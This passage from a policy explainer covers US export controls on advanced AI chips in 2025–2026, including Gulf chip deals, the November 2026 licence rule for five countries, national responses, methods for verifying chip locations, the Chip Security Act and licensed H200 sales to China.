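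BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. It kept a few parts, including an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Chip exports to the Gulf states still needed licences after May 2025 because BIS had listed those states in 2023, and the administration used the licence requirement to negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, and G42, its counterpart in the United Arab Emirates. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

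If each of those counts as one B300, each company's total is about 1.96 billion TPP. That is two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a middle-tier country for three years under ordinary licences, but slightly less than it would have allowed a single pre-approved company by the end of 2026. So the Trump administration did not obviously let the Gulf have more chips than Biden's rule would have. It mainly changed how a buyer qualified. Under the rule, any company could have applied for approval under published standards, whereas Humain and G42 got their chips through talks between governments.

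Under the terms, the Saudi and Emirati governments reportedly committed to cybersecurity measures and other guardrails against Chinese access, and to investing in the United States. The security terms address diversion directly. G42 in particular had to overcome suspicion in Washington because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, ties it said in 2024 it had cut. The investment terms do nothing to stop chips from reaching China. They are a price for access or, more charitably, a way to ensure that compute built in the Gulf does not come at the expense of compute built in America.

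Enforcement is easier in one way when the buyer is a state-backed company. If chips go missing from a Humain data centre, the United States can question a government that has a lot to lose, but it has no such counterpart when a reseller in Kuala Lumpur closes its office. However, an administration that has announced large investments from a friendly government may be reluctant to accuse it of anything. The full terms are not public, so outsiders can't judge how strict the safeguards are or what would happen if a company broke them.

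### The draft of February 2026 and Pax Silica

In February 2026 BIS reportedly circulated a draft that would have extended something like the Gulf terms to the whole world. Reuters reviewed the draft, and the Congressional Research Service summarises the Reuters report. For exports of up to 100,000 advanced chips, the buyer's government would have had to negotiate assurances with the United States. For 200,000 or more, BIS would have considered whether the foreign country was investing in American data centres or offering security guarantees.

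The AI Diffusion Rule had capped ordinary sales, but the draft instead set conditions that became stricter as orders grew, so a country willing to meet them could have bought far more. An order of 200,000 chips, even if they were only H100s, would have been about four times the old three-year allowance. The draft also avoided ranking countries by name, which had caused offence in 2025. But a small country with a secure data centre and little money to invest in the United States would have been at a disadvantage.

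BIS reportedly withdrew the draft in March 2026. By then the administration had also turned to diplomacy. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agree to cooperate on secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. The group grew out of the AI Action Plan's idea of an alliance of like-minded countries. Details issued in 2026 included a promise of faster export-control reviews for the American AI products that the administration was trying to sell abroad.

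Membership of Pax Silica does not entitle a country to chips. Singapore took part from the start, but BIS still singled it out, along with other countries, eleven months later. This was diplomatically awkward but not necessarily inconsistent, because Singapore's government may be a sincere partner while traders use its companies and ports to get around the rules.

### Five countries that now need a licence

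The licence requirement of 19 November 2026 covers advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or transferred within those countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule restored the earlier licence requirements for the countries listed in 2023, so the Gulf states remain covered.

The new requirement has no national allowance, so countries and buyers cannot plan around a published total as they could under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS can approve a Malaysian company's order for 50,000 chips or refuse its order for 50. But through licensing, BIS learns who the buyer is and where the chips will be located before they leave the factory, which it did not know when Megaspeed was buying.

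The exemption for companies with an American head office or ultimate parent matters because American cloud companies are among the largest builders of data centres in the region. If Microsoft and a Malaysian operator each want 10,000 B200s for neighbouring sites in Johor, only the Malaysian operator needs a licence. Whoever ships Microsoft's chips has to report to BIS every month.

There is a reasonable security argument for the exemption, since a large American company is easy to punish. But being based in the United States is weak evidence that a company is honest, because many of the smuggling prosecutions involve companies in California and Texas. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who may lose customers while they wait for a licensing decision. An official who wanted to promote American technology might consider that a benefit, but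 a Malaysian official probably would not.

BIS also moved to close a related route, in which a company in one of the five countries could try to design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it for an undisclosed Chinese customer. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies must carry out on chip designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement.

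The list covers only five more countries, so smugglers can look for one that is not on it, such as the Philippines. BIS can add countries quickly, but each time it will be responding to shipments that have already gone. The rule is meant to give governments a reason to act earlier. According to Stan, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or Entity List designations.

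### How Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil responded

Malaysia had the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and has 117 approved projects, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules. He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rules meant for data centres that serve third parties.

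Johari also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked for names and shipping documents. The next day a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

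In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice to the authorities, to export, trans-ship or carry through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Smugglers who label servers as something else will not apply for one, so to catch them customs officers need to know which companies had such servers in the first place.

*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia, saying that the authorities lacked proper records of the customers. The request may have been partly a way to put the responsibility back on Washington. It is also sensible, because BIS will collect much of this information through licence applications and monthly reports, and a list of importers would help Malaysian customs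 far more than another warning about diversion.

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump the same thing when they met in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

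Anwar said the American condition required chips made in Malaysia by American companies to be exported only to the United States. The November rule restricts advanced chips going into Malaysia, whoever made them, and contains no such requirement. He may have been referring to another part of the trade negotiations, which he said were continuing, or he may have confused the two. Either way, his promise to accept the condition does not settle whether Malaysia will help enforce the licence requirement against Chinese-linked data centres, which is BIS's main concern.

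Singapore's government responded more cautiously, saying on 16 November that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, two ministries said they were talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

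Singapore's government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its police can act when a buyer lies to a supplier about where servers are going, because that is fraud under Singaporean law, and this is how it has handled the cases so far. This approach would not catch a reseller who told the supplier the truth if the supplier was willing to sell anyway.

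Brazil was the surprise on the list. According to *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026), BIS never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries, but the most likely reason is a very large data centre planned at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, by TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance founded. This is plausible, but a country-wide requirement would be a roundabout way to deal with one project. ByteDance already needs a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere, and the November control on rented compute exempts recommender systems, which are the core of TikTok's business. The listing adds a check on Brazilian companies that might buy chips on someone else's behalf.

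The Brazilian government said it was assessing the impact of the US restrictions (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The plans at risk include a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy and private data centres encouraged by a national incentive scheme called Redata (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026). A government now has to ask Washington before buying a supercomputer for its own scientists, which is likely to cause resentment even if BIS approves the purchase.

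### Do strict terms push buyers towards Huawei?

The most common argument against these restrictions is that a country that cannot easily buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and then use Chinese technology for years. Trump administration officials and people in the industry have both made this argument. It holds only if Huawei has chips to sell abroad and buyers would rather take them than wait for an American licence.

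The public record from 2025 offers little support for either condition. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, presented this as proof that the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just in time. The Malaysian government withdrew the announcement within about a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Even a confirmed deployment would have been odd evidence for Sacks's claim, because Malaysian companies could still buy Nvidia chips without a licence at the time.

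Two months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to Chinese customers. Three thousand chips would be a very small share of the total for a country planning for hundreds of thousands.

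Huawei's small sales abroad have several possible explanations, so they do not refute the argument. Huawei had few chips to spare in 2025, though it planned to make many more in 2026. The United States has also discouraged foreign buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS judged in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them risked breaking the law. A Malaysian operator that installs Ascend chips might therefore endanger its supply from Nvidia. If that risk is keeping buyers away, American pressure is working, at least for now, and low sales are weak evidence of what buyers would choose without it.

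The November 2026 rule is a better test than anything in 2025, because it makes Nvidia's chips harder to get in countries where they used to be freely available. It might also bring Huawei new business, since a Chinese company that can no longer rent a large Nvidia cluster in Johor could rent Huawei's Ascend chips there instead. Data centre operators with empty halls might be willing to install them. Those chips would be unavailable to developers in China, which is not obviously a bad result for the United States.

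## Can the United States find out where its chips end up?

A licence application gives BIS the address where a buyer plans to install its chips. Checking that the chips arrive and stay there currently depends mostly on paperwork, a few site visits and tip-offs. Engineers have also found a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on AI chips sold abroad.

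### BIS and its reach

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which has to pay for writing and enforcing the rules on every controlled product, not just chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but they doubt that even this would be enough.

In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. An officer who inspected two data centres a week would reach about 100 a year, but Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects.

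BIS depends on the Chinese government for end-use checks inside China. Under a 2004 arrangement, China's Ministry of Commerce organises each check and sends its own officials along, so the company has plenty of warning. In 2022 BIS threatened to blacklist companies it could not visit, which had some effect. In August 2023 it removed 27 Chinese organisations from its Unverified List after completing checks on them. But these checks only cover buyers that BIS knows about, and buyers don't show American inspectors smuggled chips such as B200s.

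*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a Reuters finding that American agents hid tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging but sometimes inside the machines. This can work well when investigators already suspect a buyer. It doesn't help with shipments they have no reason to suspect, and smugglers who know about the trackers can search for them.

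### Customer checks, informants and penalties

The companies that sell the chips do most of the checking. They typically collect a customer's address, date of incorporation and financial statements, and some compare these with a business registry. Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to do more in high-risk cases. A seller would trace the customer's ultimate owners, ask for the address of the data centre, and use software that searches corporate records for links to blacklisted companies. Independent auditors would then confirm that the seller had done this properly, though BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. The software can miss owners who aren't in any database. Because the screening happens before the sale, it also can't catch a genuine data-centre company that resells its chips a year later.

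CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to get past customer checks and obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

Employees may see things that databases don't record, such as servers leaving a warehouse at night. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. An informant would receive $25 million to $76 million from a fine as large as the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay. The reward would be much smaller for reporting a shell company with no money to pay a fine.

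A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars if that is greater. The Applied Materials settlement was twice the value of the equipment. Cadence employees sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias of the blacklisted military university. Cadence owed only about $140 million of the $213 million in penalties, because the criminal and civil agencies credited part of each other's.

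Such fines deter a company only if it thinks BIS is likely enough to catch it. Suppose a reseller can make a $50 million profit by smuggling $100 million of servers, and would be fined $200 million if caught. The smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent, since a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. A large American manufacturer also risks its reputation and its other exports. A small foreign reseller may never pay the fine, so better detection would probably do more than higher fines to deter it.

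### Paper trails and inspections

The cheapest way to check on chips after a sale is to audit the paperwork. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the licence, invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipts, looking for discrepancies such as an order of 500 servers of which only 450 arrived. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks in their September 2026 paper and consider this one of the least effective, because a moderately capable smuggler can forge the documents. Their ratings are based on judgement rather than tests.

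On-site inspections get a high rating. The inspector reads the serial numbers on a sample of machines and compares them with a list, but often no good list exists. Export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it still has, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. Data centres that BIS has pre-approved do have to keep one, and report twice a year. Even matching serial numbers are not enough, as the replica servers in the Supermicro indictment suggest. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run. An inspector can also test whether a chip holds the secret key that its manufacturer gave it, which a replica with a copied label would lack.

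Inspecting servers by video is cheaper than visiting them. Fixed cameras can watch the servers, or an employee can carry a camera around the building while an auditor gives directions. AI-generated video makes both methods easier to fake, so the auditor has to give unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective.

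BIS could also ask to see the chips. It would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. If a data centre has secretly shipped a tenth of its chips to China, a request for 20 chips would include at least one missing chip about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, and BIS would need to request many more chips or repeat the check.

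Such requests would not greatly disrupt an honest data centre, which has to replace broken chips anyway. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips each year. However, 48 hours is long enough to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur. Requiring the owner to use a company such as FedEx or DHL would make this harder but not impossible. BIS would also need a central register of serial numbers and owners from which to choose chips.

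All these checks work best on chips that a company has declared. An inspector could find all 2,000 of a company's declared chips in Johor and still miss another 2,000 that the same people bought under a different name. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when it relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme.

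### Finding a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that people can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, proposed measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

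A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records how long the round trip took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is different each time, and another device can't answer for the chip unless someone has stolen the chip's key.

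Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be no farther away than

maximum distance in km = 200 × t ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. It could be in Johor, but it could not be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A signal would need 13 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and another 13 to return, so a chip there could never answer in less than 26. (Light travels faster through air than through fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator would use that figure in case a smuggler set up radio links, and would conclude from the 2-millisecond reply that the chip was within 300 km.)

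Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply of 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly congested network in Johor.

The method is also less useful near China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a landmark there within 2 milliseconds could still be in China. Using more landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be, because each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that landmark.

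Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private high-speed lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool a regulator who judged distance by ordinary internet delays, but not one who used the formula, because no line can beat the speed of light. If normal traffic between Singapore and Shenzhen took 45 milliseconds and a private cable cut that to 30, a regulator who expected 45 might wrongly rule out Shenzhen. A smuggler might do better to attack the equipment at either end. Anyone who took control of a landmark could report false times, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could put it in a cheap device in Johor that answered in the chip's place.

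### What a reply does not show

A valid reply shows that a particular chip was near a particular place at a particular time, but not who was using it. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor, the chip will pass every location test. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, and that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale. But regulators could learn a lot from a check every few days, which would be much easier.

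For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the cloud company's records instead. The auditor would estimate how much computing a customer had done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. A customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed would have performed about 10^24 operations, or 1 per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations. Cloud companies would have to share information, since a customer could divide its work between several of them. The two researchers presented such audits mainly as an option for the future, but BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute has made them more relevant.

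Delay checks also fail while a chip is switched off, so a crate of servers could travel from Malaysia to Shenzhen without sending a reply. Regulators would eventually notice that the chips had stopped replying, but chips also stop replying when they break or a reseller keeps them in storage.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges these weaknesses but still supports delay checks. It concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs if inspectors followed up suspicious cases. CSET considers delay checks more robust than video inspections or requests that owners send in chips, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate such requests highly. CSET also wants one organisation to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and an independent body to run the landmarks.

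### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have most of what a delay check needs. Each contains a unique key that it can use to prove its identity, a feature called attestation. Adding location checks would take a firmware update and a network of landmarks, but no new hardware. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own location check, which estimates where a chip is from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It plans to introduce this on Blackwell chips as part of optional software for managing data centre equipment. Smugglers would leave it off, though operators worried about theft might well turn it on.

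People disagree about whether the technology is ready to be required by law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Both statements could be true, since Nvidia might be able to build the system without anyone knowing how well it would work against smugglers.

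Chip designers could also add features that enforce the rules. A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, and a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely. A smuggled chip would then be useless until somebody found a way around these features. But an attacker who stole the ability to send the shutdown command could disable a hospital's computers, or half of a country's data centres.

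### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a check on exported AI chips but not these stronger features. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version unanimously in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a revised text to the House's annual defence bill.

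The June text would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Delay checks and periodic audits would both qualify. A US company could instead certify that it maintains continuous control of all its chips, and Commerce could accept the same certification from other companies it considers reliable.

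Commerce could set different requirements for different countries and companies. For example, it might require only a signed statement from Microsoft about its chips in Johor, but require a small local operator to install location software. Commerce could comply with the Act without tracking any chips electronically, although people often call it a chip-tracking bill.

The table shows the deadlines in the June text and what they would mean if the Act became law on 20 December 2026.

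| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues a final rule and requires the mechanisms | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of possible improvements | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
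| Commerce may require improvements from that review | 4 years | 20 December 2030 |

The Act has some large gaps. It excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, even though prosecutors say smugglers have shipped them to China. It also seems to cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exports or transfers them again, so it would do little to account for the GPUs Megaspeed has bought since 2023. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

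The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to let it go into the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the chip measures within days. The Act was not yet law on 9 December, and negotiators may have changed its terms since June.

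### Security holes and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia's position on its chips is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its security concern is reasonable, because any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms."

That is an overstatement. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that hinders a chip's functions or seriously weakens its cybersecurity. But the text also leaves Commerce's powers under other laws untouched, so the Act would not stop Commerce from seeking a kill switch some other way. A better reply is that a delay check does not need access to the customer's data or the ability to shut down the chip, and independent engineers could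 inspect the code to confirm it has neither.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A year later, Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

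Chinese distrust would mostly affect Nvidia's legal sales in China, such as H200 sales, because people who buy smuggled chips have already accepted bigger risks. Buyers in other countries might also dislike letting an American company or agency know where their chips are. Published code and independently run landmarks could reassure some of these buyers, but they probably would not satisfy Beijing, which would rather Chinese companies bought Chinese chips anyway.

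### Cost and weak inspection terms

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware for delay checks and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At $31,000 per H100, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial."

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also expects the Act's mandate on private companies to cost them less than $214 million a year. That second estimate covers only the cost of giving Commerce information on request. It leaves out the cost of installing and running location checks to meet new licence conditions, which the budget office does not treat as mandates because nobody has a right to an export licence.

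Ten employees may also be too few to follow up the results. If American companies had a million chips abroad and 0.45 per cent of them broke down each year, as at the supercomputing centre, about 4,500 would stop responding annually simply because they had broken. Data centres could explain most of these failures, but BIS would still have to decide which explanations to believe.

Some critics want a stricter law. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Act should require random audits instead of "periodic" ones. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman also points out that the deadline for the basic requirement grew from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year by March 2026.

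The June text is even weaker than the March version that Rehman read. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but the June text makes including it optional. Under the March version, Commerce also had to require the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable," whereas the June text ties that requirement to the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress.

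Commerce would still be free to order surprise inspections and act before the deadlines, but an administration that mainly wanted to sell more chips could use the same freedom to ask for very little. The Act would also allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not require it to. The lack of a requirement is probably a more serious weakness than the long deadlines, because an inspector who does not know how many chips a data centre should have can't tell whether any are missing.

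## Why does the United States sell some AI chips to China?

The US government licenses some sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, so they don't have to smuggle or rent every good Nvidia chip they use. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 in 2025 and the much more powerful H200 in January 2026, both times in return for a share of the money from the sales. It argues that Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia will stay dependent on American technology and buy less from Huawei. Critics reply that China cannot make enough AI chips for itself, so each sale gives the country computing power it would otherwise lack.

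### From the H20 to the H200

When BIS began requiring a licence to export H20 chips to China in April 2025, Nvidia had a large stock of them for Chinese customers and took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack."

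In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, reportedly in part because Lutnick's remark had offended them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, 15 per cent of which would be about $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would take 25 per cent. He excluded the newer Blackwell chips. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. On the same day, the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in the Texas case over smuggled H100s and H200s.

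Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the official reason for the change in the press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Bloomberg reported a more specific reason in December 2025. Officials had concluded that Huawei already had systems comparable to Nvidia's and could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If that were true, refusing to sell the H200 would deprive China of little and leave the market to Huawei.

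### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The rule of 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
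| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the TPP ceiling to fit AMD's chip, whose TPP is less than 1 per cent below it. A Blackwell chip with half the B300's processing power would have a TPP of about 28,000, which would still exceed the ceiling.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, but if Nvidia applied to ship an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, BIS would still review the application under a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them. The laboratory must have its head office in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample of each batch, as long as it picks the sample itself.

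According to the press release, the tests verify "performance and security", but the regulation only requires the laboratory to confirm technical specifications such as processing speed and memory capacity. Those checks would catch a seller who shipped a stronger chip under an H200 label, though BIS would learn nothing from them about how the buyer plans to use the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on customer screening to keep the chips from military and blacklisted users. The exporter has to describe how the buyer will keep these users out, and confirm that the chips are not for a military use. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, or without BIS's permission. Read literally, this condition could stop a company such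 as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from releasing a model that it trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not explain how the condition applies to open-weight models, and an exporter in California has no obvious way to enforce it.

The last main condition is a cap on volume. The rule's introduction limits shipments of a product to China to half of the shipments of that same product for use in the United States. The binding text applies the 50 per cent limit to combined TPP instead of units, and counts all shipments since the chip first went on sale. Press summaries often described a much looser cap of half of all chips sold to American customers, which would include Blackwell.

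For a single model, the two versions give the same limit. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, their combined TPP is 15.8 billion, so China's limit is 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. The versions could differ if one application covered several models and BIS pooled their TPP, because a seller could then send more of one chip by sending less of another. The phrase "the same advanced computing commodities" suggests that BIS would count each model separately, but the text is not entirely clear.

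The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it also prevents Nvidia from using this rule for a chip that it makes only for China. As American companies move on to newer chips, the cap for the H200 stops growing but does not shrink, and Nvidia can still use what is left of it.

### A tariff in place of an export tax

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The 15 per cent arrangement for the H20 looked very much like an export tax, even though Nvidia had agreed to it. It was also hard to reconcile with the Export Control Reform Act, which prohibits BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government's best reply on the constitutional point was that H20s went directly from Asia to China, so they were not exported from any American state. In August 2025 Nvidia said the government had not yet published a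 regulation implementing the arrangement.

For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of imported AI chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. An H200 bound for China now incurs the tariff when it arrives in the United States for testing. Importers can often reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, so the tariff raises money only if the government refuses that refund.

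The government can say that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country. A challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected on entry. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the cargo's value and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge of 25 per cent of a chip's value likewise has little to do with the cost of any government service. It is also odd to treat these imports as a security threat when they enter the country only because BIS requires testing there.

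Nvidia would be the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it needs BIS's licences far more than it needs the money back, so the question may never reach a court.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in China, while licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang has an interest in the sales, but each claim can be checked separately.

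Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia is strongest in software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company has developed since the 2000s, and much of the world's AI code relies on it. A developer who switches to Huawei has to adapt that code to a different platform, fix new bugs and work without some tools. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete the run and gone back to Nvidia for training.

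It is less clear what the United States gains from that preference, because chips already in China would keep working for years after a cut-off. Beijing can also require companies to use Chinese chips for part of their work, so that their engineers learn both platforms and can switch gradually.

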